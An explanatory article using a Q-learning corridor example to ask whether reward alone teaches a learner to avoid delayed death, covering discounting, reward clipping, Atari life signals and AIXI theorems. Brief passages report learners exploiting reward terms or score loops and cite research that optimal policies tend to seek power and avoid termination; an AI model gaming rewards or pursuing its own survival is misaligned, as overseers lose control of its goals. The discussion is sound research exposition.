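# Can a reinforcement learner given only the environment's own reward learn to avoid delayed penalties such as death?

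## The question and the learning rule behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown correct behaviour. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour actions that lead to larger rewards. The reward can arrive long after the choice that earned it. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s learned to play at expert level even though it received a reward only at the end of each game.

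Losses can also be delayed. A driver who skips an oil change saves an afternoon, but the engine seizes some months later. Most drivers don't have to learn this from experience because somebody warned them. A reinforcement learner without such a warning has to ruin an engine, probably more than one, and then work out which of its thousands of earlier actions caused the failure.

Can a reinforcement learner learn to avoid delayed penalties such as death if it receives only the environment's own reward, meaning the number the task itself provides (a game's score, for example)? People who hold the purist position think a learner should train on that number alone, with no added fear, hints or penalties. They expect a capable enough learner to discover for itself that some choices kill it much later. Death is the main case because it is the most clear-cut. A game character falls into a pit, or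 a simulated robot topples over, and the attempt ends. The same reasoning applies to any loss that arrives many steps after the choice that caused it.

This question is easier to answer by working through the arithmetic for a specific learner. Q-learning is a good choice because it is simple enough to follow by hand and is the basis of the deep Q-network, which Google DeepMind used to reach roughly human-level scores on many Atari games in 2015. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the full proof that it finds the best behaviour under certain conditions.

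### States, rewards and returns

The learner interacts with its environment (everything outside its direct control) in steps. At each step the learner is in some **state**, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. It picks an **action**, and the environment returns a new state and a **reward**, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. A **policy** is a rule that gives the action to pick in each state, or the probability of picking each action.

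An **episode** is one run from a starting state to an ending. **Termination** is the ending itself: after it no more rewards arrive, good or bad. A **reset** then puts the learner back in a starting state with everything it has learned intact. It is easy to run termination and reset together, since most games do both in the same instant, but they do different jobs. Termination is what makes death costly or cheap, and the reset is what lets a learner profit from having died. (Readers who go back to the original paper should know that Watkins and Dayan use "episode" for a single step.)

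A learner that wanted only the next reward would never avoid anything delayed. What Q-learning tries to maximise is the **discounted return**, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with each one shrunk according to how far off it is:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is the **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1. At a gamma of 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its value, one a hundred steps away for about 37%, and one five hundred steps away for less than 1%. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. If every episode is sure to end eventually, gamma can equal 1, and Watkins and Dayan sketch how their proof extends to that case. The designer usually picks gamma, so even a learner given only the environment's own reward uses one setting that the environment did not supply.

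The method is named after the **Q-value** of an action in a state, which is the expected discounted return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible afterwards. A learner that knows the Q-values doesn't need to plan, because it can take the action with the largest Q-value in each state. There is only one correct set of Q-values, even if several policies tie for best.

### The corridor example

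The smallest task that contains the whole problem has one real decision in it. At the start the learner chooses between two actions:

- "Leave" ends the episode at once, with a reward of 0.
- "Take" pays +1 at once and puts the learner into a corridor of n cells.

In each cell of the corridor, the only action is to walk on. Each step gives a reward of 0, except the step out of the last cell, which kills the learner and gives −100. Death comes exactly n steps after the choice. The environment is deterministic, and every episode starts from the same place, whether the learner left or died in the previous one.

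"Leave" is worth 0. "Take" is worth the immediate +1 plus the penalty after n rounds of discounting:

value of "take" = 1 − 100 × γⁿ

With gamma at 0.99 and a corridor of 100 cells, γⁿ is about 0.366, so "take" is worth 1 − 36.6, or about −35.6. Leaving is the right choice by a wide margin. The correct values along the corridor are as follows.

| Decision | Steps before the fatal one | Correct Q-value |
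|---|---|---|
| Walk on from cell 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Walk on from cell 99 | 1 | −99 |
| Walk on from cell 51 | 49 | −61.1 |
| Walk on from cell 1 | 99 | −37.0 |
| "Take" at the start | 100 | −35.6 |

Discounting removes nearly two thirds of the penalty before it reaches the only point where the learner can act to avoid it, but in this version plenty remains.

The corridor is in most ways an easy test, because it has no randomness and no later decisions that could have contributed to the outcome. Real tasks are messier, but some have helpful features that the corridor lacks, such as shorter, similar-looking corridors where the learner can learn the same lesson sooner.

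### The Q-learning update

The learner does not know any of the numbers in that table. It keeps its own table of estimates, one entry for each action in each state, and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Reading from the left:

- s is the state the learner was in, and a is the action it took there.
- Q(s, a) is its current estimate for that pair, and the arrow means "replace with".
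- r is the reward that has just arrived.
- s′ is the state the learner has just reached. The max runs over every action b available there and picks out the highest estimate. If the episode has terminated, this term is 0.
- γ is the discount factor, which shrinks the value of s′ because it lies one step further on.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves.

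The first two terms in the bracket, r + γ max Q(s′, b), are the target, a new estimate of the action's value based on the reward received and the learner's current estimate of the next state's value. The whole bracket is the gap between the target and the old estimate. An alpha of 1 would close the gap completely, and an alpha of 0.1 would close a tenth of it. When outcomes are random, small steps are useful because they average over good and bad luck.

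Each update uses the reward from a single step and accounts for later rewards only through the estimate for s′, which may be badly wrong early in training. In the corridor, suppose every estimate starts at 0 and alpha is 0.5. The two actions at the start are tied, and the learner happens to pick "take". The reward is +1 and the first cell has an estimate of 0, so the target is 1 and the estimate for "take" rises to 0.5. The next 99 steps give no reward and lead to cells with estimates of 0, so no estimates change. The last step has a target of −100, which lowers the estimate for the last cell to −50.

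After one death, the learner rates "take" at 0.5 and "leave" at 0 in the start state, so the fatal choice now looks better than the safe one. If it takes again, the estimate for "take" rises to 0.75, while the penalty reaches only the second-to-last cell. The algorithm is working correctly, but until the penalty propagates back to the start, the estimates there reflect only the +1.

### Choosing actions, with or without a model

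The learner also needs a way to choose actions, which the update does not provide. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it could settle early on a mediocre one and never discover a better one. The common remedy is **epsilon-greedy** choice. With probability 1 − ε (epsilon), the learner takes the action it currently rates best, and with probability ε it picks at random among all available actions, including the best-rated one. An **exploration schedule** sets how ε changes over time, typically from a high value down towards zero.

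The learner has two actions at the start of the corridor, so with an ε of 0.1 it picks the lower-rated one in 5% of episodes. Even a learner that has perfect Q-values, and so has learned to avoid death, would therefore still die at about that rate. Anyone judging a trained learner by its deaths needs to know whether exploration was still on when they were counted.

The cliff walk, a well-known teaching example, shows this gap between a learner's estimates and its behavior. A learner crosses a grid from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Q-learning learns the correct values for the shortest route, which runs along the edge, but keeps falling off because of its own random moves. Sarsa, a close relative, replaces the max in the update with the estimate for the action the learner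 actually takes next. Its estimates therefore account for the random moves, and it learns a longer route away from the edge. Sarsa collects more reward while exploration continues at a constant rate, but both methods end up on the shortest route if exploration fades to nothing. In the corridor, the two rules give the same answer because the learner has no more choices to make after "take".

Both of these rules are **model-free**, meaning the learner stores how good each action is but not what it leads to. A **model-based** learner also records what each action leads to, and can plan with that record. This makes a large difference in the corridor, because after a single trip a model-based learner has recorded every link in the chain from "take" to the death. It can run the update over its remembered steps from last to first, with alpha at 1, and arrive at −35.6 before the next episode begins.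 It still needs that first trip unless someone gives it the model in advance.

The distinction between the two is not sharp. Watkins and Dayan point out that a Q-learner that remembers its past steps can apply the update to each of them more than once. With unlimited reuse, this is equivalent to working out the best actions for the world as the learner has sampled it so far. That sample may be unrepresentative, which matters a lot in a noisy world but not at all in the corridor.

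### Three questions in one

"Can a reinforcement learner learn to avoid death?" is at least three questions, and much of the disagreement about reward-only training comes from using evidence about one to answer another.

Whether avoiding death is optimal under the given reward depends on the task and the discount factor, not on the learner. In the corridor, avoiding death is optimal if the value of "take", 1 − 100 × γⁿ, is below zero. Lowering gamma from 0.99 to 0.9, with everything else unchanged, raises that value to about +0.997. A flawless learner would then take the +1 and die in every episode, which is correct by the standard its designer set. Every combination of reward and penalty has a break-even delay, beyond which more training only strengthens the learner's preference for the fatal choice.

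Whether the learner converges to that optimum depends on its learning rule, how it explores, and what happens after a death. Watkins and Dayan proved that a learner with a separate table entry for each state and action does converge, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. Without the restart, the corridor's optimum is unchanged, but the model-free learner from the worked example dies once with "take" rated at 0.5 and has no chance to revise that rating.

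Convergence guarantees the right answer only in the limit of endless experience. A learner that is certain to converge can still need too many deaths to be practical, especially where each death takes an hour of computing or destroys a real robot.

These questions are easy to confuse. The proof that Q-learning converges answers the second question but not the first, because the learner will not learn to avoid death if dying is optimal. Similarly, if a learner still walks into the pit after a week of play, that doesn't show that reward alone cannot teach it to avoid the pit. It may be learning slowly, it may have stopped exploring too soon, or walking into the pit may be optimal under the reward. More training would help in the first case but would be wasted in the last. The purist claim about capable learners mainly concerns the second and third questions. It doesn't answer the first, since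 a more capable learner is simply better at finding whatever optimum the reward defines.

For a learner to end up avoiding a delayed death on the environment's own reward alone, then, a number of things have to hold:

- The reward really is the environment's own, with no help slipped in under another name.
- Under that reward, and at the chosen discount factor, avoiding the death is worth more than whatever the fatal choice pays.
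- The learner keeps trying every action in every state, and no death takes away its chance to try again.
- The available experience covers the number of trials that convergence needs in practice.
- The penalty travels all the way back to the choice that caused it.
- The avoidance lasts, even once the learner has become good enough that it hardly ever dies.

Greater capability may make some of these conditions easier to meet without affecting others. If a condition is not met, the designer has to decide whether to add a warning signal or some other help.

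## What counts as the environment's own reward, and why purists want nothing added

In the corridor the environment's own reward is easy to identify, because the rules of the example list every payment. Few real tasks come with such a list. Somebody has to decide which number the learner will see, and people who want "nothing added" to that number can mean quite different things by it. At least three rules go under the name of purism:

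- The nothing-added rule: the designer passes on the number that the task pays out and leaves it alone.
- The goals-only rule: the designer may choose the reward, but it should express what the learner is to achieve and not how to achieve it.
- The no-inner-reward rule: the learner should not produce extra reward for itself, for example out of curiosity or fear.

Suppose a video game's score doesn't fall when the player dies. A designer who subtracts 10 points for each death breaks the nothing-added rule, but the goals-only rule permits the penalty if the designer really does mind deaths. The goals-only rule forbids a penalty for walking near the edge of a pit, because that penalty is advice about how to stay alive. A learner that receives the plain score but gives itself a bonus for every room it hasn't seen before breaks only the no-inner-reward rule. Strictly speaking, training on the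 environment's own reward alone means obeying both the nothing-added rule and the no-inner-reward rule.

### What the standard textbook asks for

The field's standard textbook states the goals-only rule most clearly. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) write that the reward signal is not the place to give the learner prior knowledge about how to do the task. In their example, a chess program should get reward only for winning. If it also got reward for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, it might find a way to capture pieces even if that meant losing the game.

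Sutton and Barto, though, do not hold that nothing should be added to the environment's reward. In their account, the designer sets up the reward, and their examples include several penalties. A robot arm that moves objects loses a little for jerky motion. A robot that collects empty cans earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, which is like a mild death followed by a reset. They also suggest a negative reward when the robot bumps into things, "or when somebody yells at it". The yell is the hardest of these to classify, because people yell about damage already done but also about damage they see coming, and a yell of the second kind gives the robot a hint in advance.

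In the same chapter, Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between the learner and its environment, which matters for anyone who objects to "added fear". They count anything the learner cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles and skeleton. Rewards are presumably computed inside the body, but they also count as external because they define the task and the learner must not be able to rewrite them.

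An animal's fear arises in its own brain, but if the part of the brain that learns can't switch the fear off, this rule counts the fear as coming from outside that part, like any other reward. So a signal's location doesn't settle whether it is an addition. The relevant questions are whether the task itself provides the signal and, if not, what does (evolution for the animal, a designer for the robot).

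### What Silver and Sutton defend

Purists often cite *Reward is enough*, in which Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. According to this hypothesis, pursuing reward is sufficient to produce abilities such as perception, knowledge and learning, but it leaves open which reward that is and who writes it.

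Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, note that the hypothesis may cover environments with people in them and rewards based on human feedback. They also say that one simple reward could be sufficient only if the learner optimises it "with great effectiveness". These claims are compatible with a penalty for death, which an ordinary learner may need.

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton are more specific about where reward should come from, distinguishing *grounded* rewards, which measure what an action led to, from human prejudgement, where an expert scores the action before anyone has seen the result. A person who reports that a cake tasted good is giving a grounded reward, while an expert who scores the recipe without baking it is prejudging. People can therefore supply grounded reward as long as they report consequences. In the corridor, the −100 is grounded,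 but an expert who gives "take" a low score at the moment of choice is prejudging, even if the expert is right.

Silver and Sutton then move far from the rule that nothing should be added to the environment's reward. They sketch a reward function that is a neural network, which takes in the learner's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, the number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the mixture would be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction. In a footnote they describe this as constructing an intrinsic reward function in the service of an overall objective. They also count curiosity-driven exploration among the powerful ideas of early reinforcement learning, which leaves little of the rule against inner rewards either.

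Sutton's interviews sound more radical, but they are mostly about whether agents should learn from their own experience or from people, not about adding to the reward. In September 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a learner should do things and see what happens, whereas large language models learn what a person did in a given situation. He also called learning from experience the scalable method, because no one has to tell the learner what works. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents the company he has since founded with Javed, his former student, as an attempt to build agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us".

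These statements are about the data a learner should learn from, and they don't settle what its reward may contain. According to one summary of the Patel interview, *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton said that the reward for a general intelligence would include avoiding pain, acquiring pleasure and increasing its understanding of the environment. The last of these is an inner reward.

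The strictest version of the purist position is hard to attribute to the people usually associated with it. It is closer to a working rule for benchmarks, where researchers want to know how much a learning method can do without help.

### The case for adding nothing

The chess example is one instance of a general worry, which is that a learner will exploit whatever the designer adds. The corridor gives a sharper instance. Suppose the designer wants to encourage survival, and adds +1 for every step after which the learner is still alive and in play. "Leave" ends the episode at once and still earns 0. "Take" now collects 100 survival bonuses on the way to the fatal step, and with gamma at 0.99 these are worth about 63.4 at the moment of choice:

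value of "take" = −35.6 + 63.4 = +27.8

The bonus for staying alive has made the fatal choice the best one, as would any bonus above about 0.56 per step. The designer forgot that leaving early is the safe choice here. The bonus was meant only as encouragement, but the learner has no information about that intent.

A learner can also exploit the environment's original reward. Some Atari games let a player circle forever collecting small amounts of points, and a learner trained on the score may do that and ignore what a human player would call the goal. The risk of exploitation is a good reason to use few reward terms and to check each one, but it doesn't show that the original reward is safe.

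A designer can also be wrong. Suppose the learner has died in several corridors, so the designer subtracts 2 from every "take" as a warning. In the next corridor, the last step gives a reward of +2 instead of −100. Taking is worth 1 + 2 × 0.366, or about +1.73, so the learner should accept. With the warning included, the value is about −0.27, and even a learner that has converged perfectly will always decline. Silver and Sutton make the general point that a learner whose actions are prejudged by a human rater cannot discover better strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

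The argument from scale goes back to Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the essay's claim that the biggest advances have come from machines that use a great deal of computing and very little built-in knowledge, while researchers who build in their own intuitions eventually lose. Applied to rewards, the lesson is that designers can write warnings only for the dangers they have thought of, and those warnings cover a smaller share of the dangers as the learner moves into a larger world.

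Silver and Sutton's recent example of what experience can do is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. A failed proof uses only computing time. The argument from scale depends on the learner being able to fail many times without serious harm, and a learner whose failures destroy equipment can't do that.

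Even in simulation, the number of failures a learner can learn from may be limited, and then the best reward to train on may not be the one the designer cares about. In the corridor, the penalty needs more than a hundred deaths to reach the estimate for "take". If the designer can allow only fifty, the purist learner will still prefer "take" after all of them. A learner with the extra −2 receives a reward of −1 the first time it takes, rates "take" at −0.5 with alpha at 0.5, and leaves from then on, apart from exploratory moves. Measured by the original reward, without the extra −2, it does far better than the purist learner.

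### Somebody has to write the reward

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has raised the more basic objection that the world returns states, not rewards. When a robot takes a bad step and ends up lying at the foot of the stairs, somebody has to decide that this counts as −100, because no sensor provides that number.

Even when a game keeps score, something has to read the score and pass it to the learner. In an emulator, software does this, so the step is easy to overlook. In *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, John Carmack (2025), who co-founded the game studio id Software and now runs the AI company Keen Technologies, describes a laptop that learns to play on a physical Atari console, using a camera pointed at the screen and motors that move the joystick. To his surprise, the hardest part was reading the score reliably. His team wrote several score readers and still worried that they would malfunction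 in public. They dropped some games altogether, including *Yar's Revenge*, which hides the score most of the time, and *Berzerk*, which moves it around.

Even what counts as a win at Go depends on the choice of scoring rules. According to *The reward problem* (2024), a workshop paper on where rewards come from, AlphaGo and its successors trained on one set of rules, chosen because it gives a computable result for every possible game. Most other rule sets give the same result in most cases but differ in rare positions. The paper also quotes a 2007 remark that designing a reward "takes a lot of trial and error".

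Sutton and Barto could accept all of this, since they never claimed that rewards occur naturally. The objection is to the rule that nothing should be added. If a person had to write the reward anyway, "nothing added" only means that the person stopped at some point. Leaving out a penalty for falling is a design decision for a robot on a staircase, just as including one would be, so the argument has to be about whether the person stopped at a good point.

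Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws the stronger conclusion that reward functions deserve their own research field. In *Reward Function Design* he asks which rewards, if any, would produce agents that do not ruthlessly seek power, and he takes human social instincts as evidence that such rewards exist. On this view the choice of reward largely determines what kind of agent results, so designers influence the agent even if they decline to think about its reward.

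A discussion under Byrnes's earlier post, *Reward is not enough*, shows that the rule against inner rewards is also hard to apply. One commenter describes an agent in which a planner pursues a learned prediction of reward, while another routine keeps correcting that prediction towards the real signal. The planner alone is not maximising the environment's reward, but the two together are. Similarly, in Q-learning, after one death in the corridor, the learner acts on its own estimate of 0.5 for "take", a reward the environment never gave. If an estimate may guide behaviour, so may an estimate of danger, and at some point it becomes a matter of taste whether to call that estimate fear. A workable distinction is that later rewards can correct an estimate, whereas an inner reward is part of the sum the learner is trying to maximise.

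Other critics question the reward hypothesis itself, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field. Death is a good test of the hypothesis. Suppose a designer wants the learner never to take a fatal corridor, however large the reward for doing so. If death brings a penalty of 100 after a delay of 100 steps, and gamma is 0.99, any immediate reward above about 36.6 makes the corridor worth taking. A larger penalty raises this threshold but doesn't remove it, so no finite penalty can express "never" unless the rewards have a known upper limit. In most practical tasks they do, and the designer can set the penalty high enough.

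People may not fully fit the hypothesis either. In the comments on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes's reply to the 2025 essay, a reader brings up a captured revolutionary who lets his captors torture him to death rather than reveal a secret. The reader's partial explanation is that evolution gave people something like a preference over how the world turns out, which can outweigh the pain they feel.

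The formal reply to *Reward is enough* is narrower. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander (2021) observes that designing reinforcement learners is a human ability and asks whether any environment rewards a learner for doing it. This question tests how broadly the paper's claim applies, but it has little bearing on delayed penalties, since a learner can avoid pits without being able to design another learner.

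### Atari: the score and the lives

Atari games are the natural test case because researchers didn't design the reward to suit their own experiments. The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed how researchers had been using the platform and listed among its strengths that an independent party developed the games, which avoids experimenter's bias. At each step the learner typically receives the change in the score as its reward.

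Almost all Atari learners rescale the change in score before using it as a reward, because points vary enormously between games and within them. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, a dot is worth 10 points and some bonus items are worth thousands. Mnih and colleagues, who built the deep Q-network, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. This let them use the same settings for every game, but their learner could not distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, as Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. Carmack reports that learning also works without clipping, but more slowly.

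Clipping looks like housekeeping, but it can reverse the lesson about death. In the corridor it leaves the +1 as it is and turns the −100 into −1:

value of "take" with clipped rewards = 1 − 1 × 0.366 = +0.63

A learner trained on clipped rewards should take the +1 and die. Clipping means the learner is no longer solving the environment's own problem, even though no term was added to the reward.

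Many Atari games give the player several lives and count them separately from the score. Losing one usually takes no points away, but it reduces the chance to score more later, and the learner has to work that out from experience. The emulator can also report each lost life to the software around the learner, so researchers have to decide whether to use this signal and for what.

In the first benchmark results on the platform, an episode ended only when the game was over. Machado and colleagues say that this often makes it difficult for a learner to learn what losing a life means. After a death the game puts the player back and continues, so the next screen looks much like any other and the player can still score plenty of points. The real penalty comes only when the last life is lost, which may be thousands of steps later.

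Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by ending the training episode at each lost life, while still evaluating the learner on whole games. The Q-learning target includes no reward from after an episode ends, so it now leaves out all points that come after a lost life. This adds no penalty and leaves the score unchanged, but losing a life now lowers the target on the step where it happens.

The game itself doesn't impose this penalty, though. Machado and colleagues report that other researchers found the life signal could harm performance. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a learner that treats each death as the end of the game will pass up trades that would raise its score, such as giving up one of three lives for a large bonus. Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only at game over, partly because the benefit of the life signal was questionable and partly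 because they wanted learners to rely on as little game-specific information as possible.

Castro trained a deep Q-network both ways, with five runs for each setting, and concluded that the choice can have a large impact on performance. He presents the result as learning curves and gives no overall figure for the size of the effect. He does not recommend one setting over the other, but he criticizes researchers for not stating which one they used.

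Many researchers may not know that they have made a choice about the life signal, because most people run Atari experiments through software libraries whose defaults differ. According to Castro, Dopamine and Gymnasium leave the signal off by default, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 turn it on. Two teams could train the same algorithm on the same game and report in good faith that their learner was given only the score, yet have given it different information about death. Machado and colleagues had found both practices common in published work years earlier.

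Whether the life signal breaks the nothing-added rule is partly a question of wording. Castro treats the signal as part of the environment's dynamics, not its reward, and the reward is indeed unchanged. But the designer chose to count a lost life as an ending because this teaches the learner to avoid losing lives, so the signal is in effect a hint about death. Whether an Atari result is evidence that reward alone teaches a learner to stay alive therefore depends on how the experiment handled lost lives.

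A learner can also draw unintended lessons from how an episode ends. Carmack warns that if an experimenter switches games in the middle of an episode, the algorithm may treat the switch as a death with no visible cause and learn a false cause for it. He wants interruptions to be signaled separately from deaths.

### Paying only at the end

Carmack also has a proposal in the opposite direction, which is to withhold points during play and give the agent the total when it loses a life or the game ends. He argues that most valuable work consists of long sequences of actions rewarded only at the end, and that human players hardly look at the score while they play. Some scores are also misleading from moment to moment, as in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, which give more points for higher targets. The change would turn every Atari game into a hard exploration problem like *Montezuma's Revenge*,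 which is notorious for its rare rewards.

Under this proposal, the learner in the corridor would receive nothing for "take" and −99 at the moment of death. After the first death, its estimate for "take" would still be 0, the same as for "leave", instead of 0.5. The penalty would reach the estimate for "take" no faster, but until then the learner would have no positive reason to enter the corridor. In a full-length game, however, the proposal would remove the running score, which is the main clue to which of several thousand moves helped.

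To make up for that, Carmack looks to curiosity. He imagines a learner that rewards itself for discovering things and might even teach itself to read the score on the screen. His scheme therefore allows little reward from the environment but lets the learner generate plenty of its own. However, curiosity can also make death harder to avoid, because a bonus for every unfamiliar cell would draw a new learner straight into the corridor and keep drawing it in until the cells were familiar.

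Giving the accumulated score as a reward at death can also encourage a learner to die early if it discounts future rewards. Suppose it has collected 50 points and could survive for another 100 steps, collecting 20 more. Dying now gives a reward of 50, while dying after those steps gives 70. With gamma at 0.99, the later reward is worth only 25.6 now, so the best policy is to jump into the nearest pit. With gamma at 0.9999, it is worth about 69.3, so the learner does better by staying alive.

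## Checking that the reward makes death worth avoiding

The learner that jumps into a pit to collect its 50 points early is correctly maximizing its discounted return. Its designer could have predicted the jump before training by comparing the highest discounted return the learner can get if it ends up in the pit with the highest it can get if it stays out.

The comparison needs the reward function, the conditions that end an episode, the discount factor and the length of a time step, which published work doesn't always state. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions, most of which a designer can run without training anything. One check is whether the write-up states those four things. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and examined ten closely. For those ten, they typically had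 to write to the researchers to pin down the task. Most of the reward functions failed the tests in the first three checks.

### When death only ends the income

In simulated robotics, death often carries no penalty and only stops the rewards. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on learning with recovery interventions, lists the rewards three robot tasks give on the step that ends an episode. HalfCheetah gives −1 and the Go1 robot task gives 0. Ant still gives its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus that step's control and contact penalties, so the reward on its fatal step is much like the reward on any other.

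A learner can still learn to avoid such a death. In an income version of the corridor, there is no −100, and after either choice the learner receives a reward of 0.1 on every step it is alive. If it chooses "leave", it lives forever. "Take" gives it an extra +1 immediately, but it dies n steps later and receives nothing more.

With gamma at 0.99 and a reward of 0.1 per step, living forever has a discounted return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. The Q-learning target for an ordinary step is therefore 0.1 + 0.99 × 10, which is also 10. The fatal step ends the episode, so the second term is 0 and the target is just that step's reward. The estimate for dying ends up about 10 below the estimate for living, even though the reward includes no explicit penalty for death. By the same arithmetic, the loss of Ant's healthy bonus alone lowers the estimate for a fall by about 99.

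If the sign is reversed, so that every step gives a reward of −0.1, an endless life is worth −10 and death is still worth 0. The best policy is then to die at once. Designers often use such a penalty to make a learner hurry. Adding a goal makes survival worthwhile only if the goal is near enough. If an exit m steps ahead gives a reward of 10, walking there is worth 20 × γᵐ − 10, which is negative once m reaches 69. A learner next to a pit would therefore do better to jump in than to walk to an exit 80 steps away.

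*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (2023) describes the value of zero assigned after termination as a hidden bias. It undervalues endings when all rewards are positive and overvalues them when all rewards are negative. The paper instead sets the value after termination deliberately low, whatever the rewards are. This discourages early death, but it is in effect an added death penalty, so it is ruled out if the learner may use only the environment's own reward.

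### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant to every reward can turn a penalty for each step alive into a reward, but it doesn't change which actions are best as long as the task never ends. Adding c to each reward raises every discounted value by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation* (2022) relies on this result and uses constant shifts to change how a learner explores without changing its optimal policy.

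The result fails when the learner's choices affect how long an episode lasts, because the constant is then added more times in a longer episode. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward in the income version changes the reward for each step alive to −0.1, so the best policy changes from staying alive forever to dying as soon as possible.

The fix is to shift the reward after death as well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) addresses the same problem in rewards learned from human preferences, where the data don't determine the constant. It replaces the end of an episode with an absorbing state, which the learner can never leave and where the reward is 0 at every step. If a designer then subtracts 0.2 everywhere, including in the absorbing state, death is worth −20 and life −10, so life is still better by 10.

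Shifting the rewards can harm learning in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a learner to tune a search algorithm while it ran, and added a fixed constant between −5 and +5 to every reward. Some negative constants improved the results, but with positive ones the learner failed completely on problems larger than size 50. The paper studies the shift as an aid to exploration. If a run ends when the search succeeds, as is usual for such tasks, a positive constant also rewards the learner for delaying success.

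### A perfect agent that seeks death

AIXI is a good test of whether a sufficiently intelligent agent would value its life whatever the constant. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans as well as possible given what it has seen. Nobody can build it, because it is uncomputable.

AIXI's models of the world have an odd feature, which is that the probabilities they give to the next observation may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, since a dead agent observes nothing:

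probability of death = 1 − total probability of all possible next observations

If a model assigns probability 0.7 to one observation and 0.2 to the only other possible one, the remaining 0.1 is the agent's chance of dying on this step. Martin and colleagues prove that a value-maximising agent treats this exactly like a 0.1 chance of entering a state where the reward is always 0. No one has to choose that 0, because the sum includes no rewards after death.

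Their next two theorems concern a version of the agent that already knows its true environment. If all rewards are zero or positive, and some action has a nonzero value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. This is because death has a value of 0, which is lower than the value of the alternative in the first case and higher in the second. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

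This agent knows everything relevant and plans perfectly, so neither ignorance nor poor exploration can explain the change. This is evidence against the view that capability alone makes an agent try to survive. An ordinary Q-learner depends on the reward range in the same way, because its update also sets the value after termination to 0. However, the theorems cover only certain and immediate death, not how much delay an agent will tolerate.

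Martin and colleagues also examine AIXI proper, which has to learn what its environment is like. As it survives more risks, it becomes more confident that it was never in danger. Suppose an action kills with probability 0.1, and the agent compares the true model with an otherwise identical one in which the action is harmless. Each survival multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by 0.9, so after 50 survivals they are about half a percent of their initial value. Only the agent's own death would be evidence for the true model, and the agent can't learn from that. An agent that never tries the action keeps its original belief that the action might kill it.

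The paper ends by tentatively proposing death-seeking as a safety device, so that an AI system would shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so. The paper also notes that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that policies with the best long-run average reward tend to avoid terminal states. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), illustrates the reasoning with a Pac-Man example in which one move leads to death and the other keeps two outcomes open. For every set of rewards that makes death the best outcome, swapping rewards between outcomes gives two others that make survival best. Most possible rewards therefore favour staying alive. But a designer chooses one particular reward, and the software usually fixes the value of death at 0, so if every step gives a negative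 reward, the chosen reward is among the minority that favour dying.

### The break-even delay

In the original corridor, death does carry a penalty, and the question is how much of it survives discounting. "Take" is worth 1 − 100 × γⁿ. The learner should be indifferent when this equals zero, that is, when γⁿ = 1/100. Taking natural logarithms gives the break-even delay:

n = ln(100) / ln(1/γ)

With gamma at 0.99, this is 4.605/0.01005, or about 458 steps. Leaving is slightly better if the corridor has 458 cells, but taking is better if it has 459 or more. In those longer corridors, "take" is the correct answer to the problem the designer has set, so more learning won't change it.

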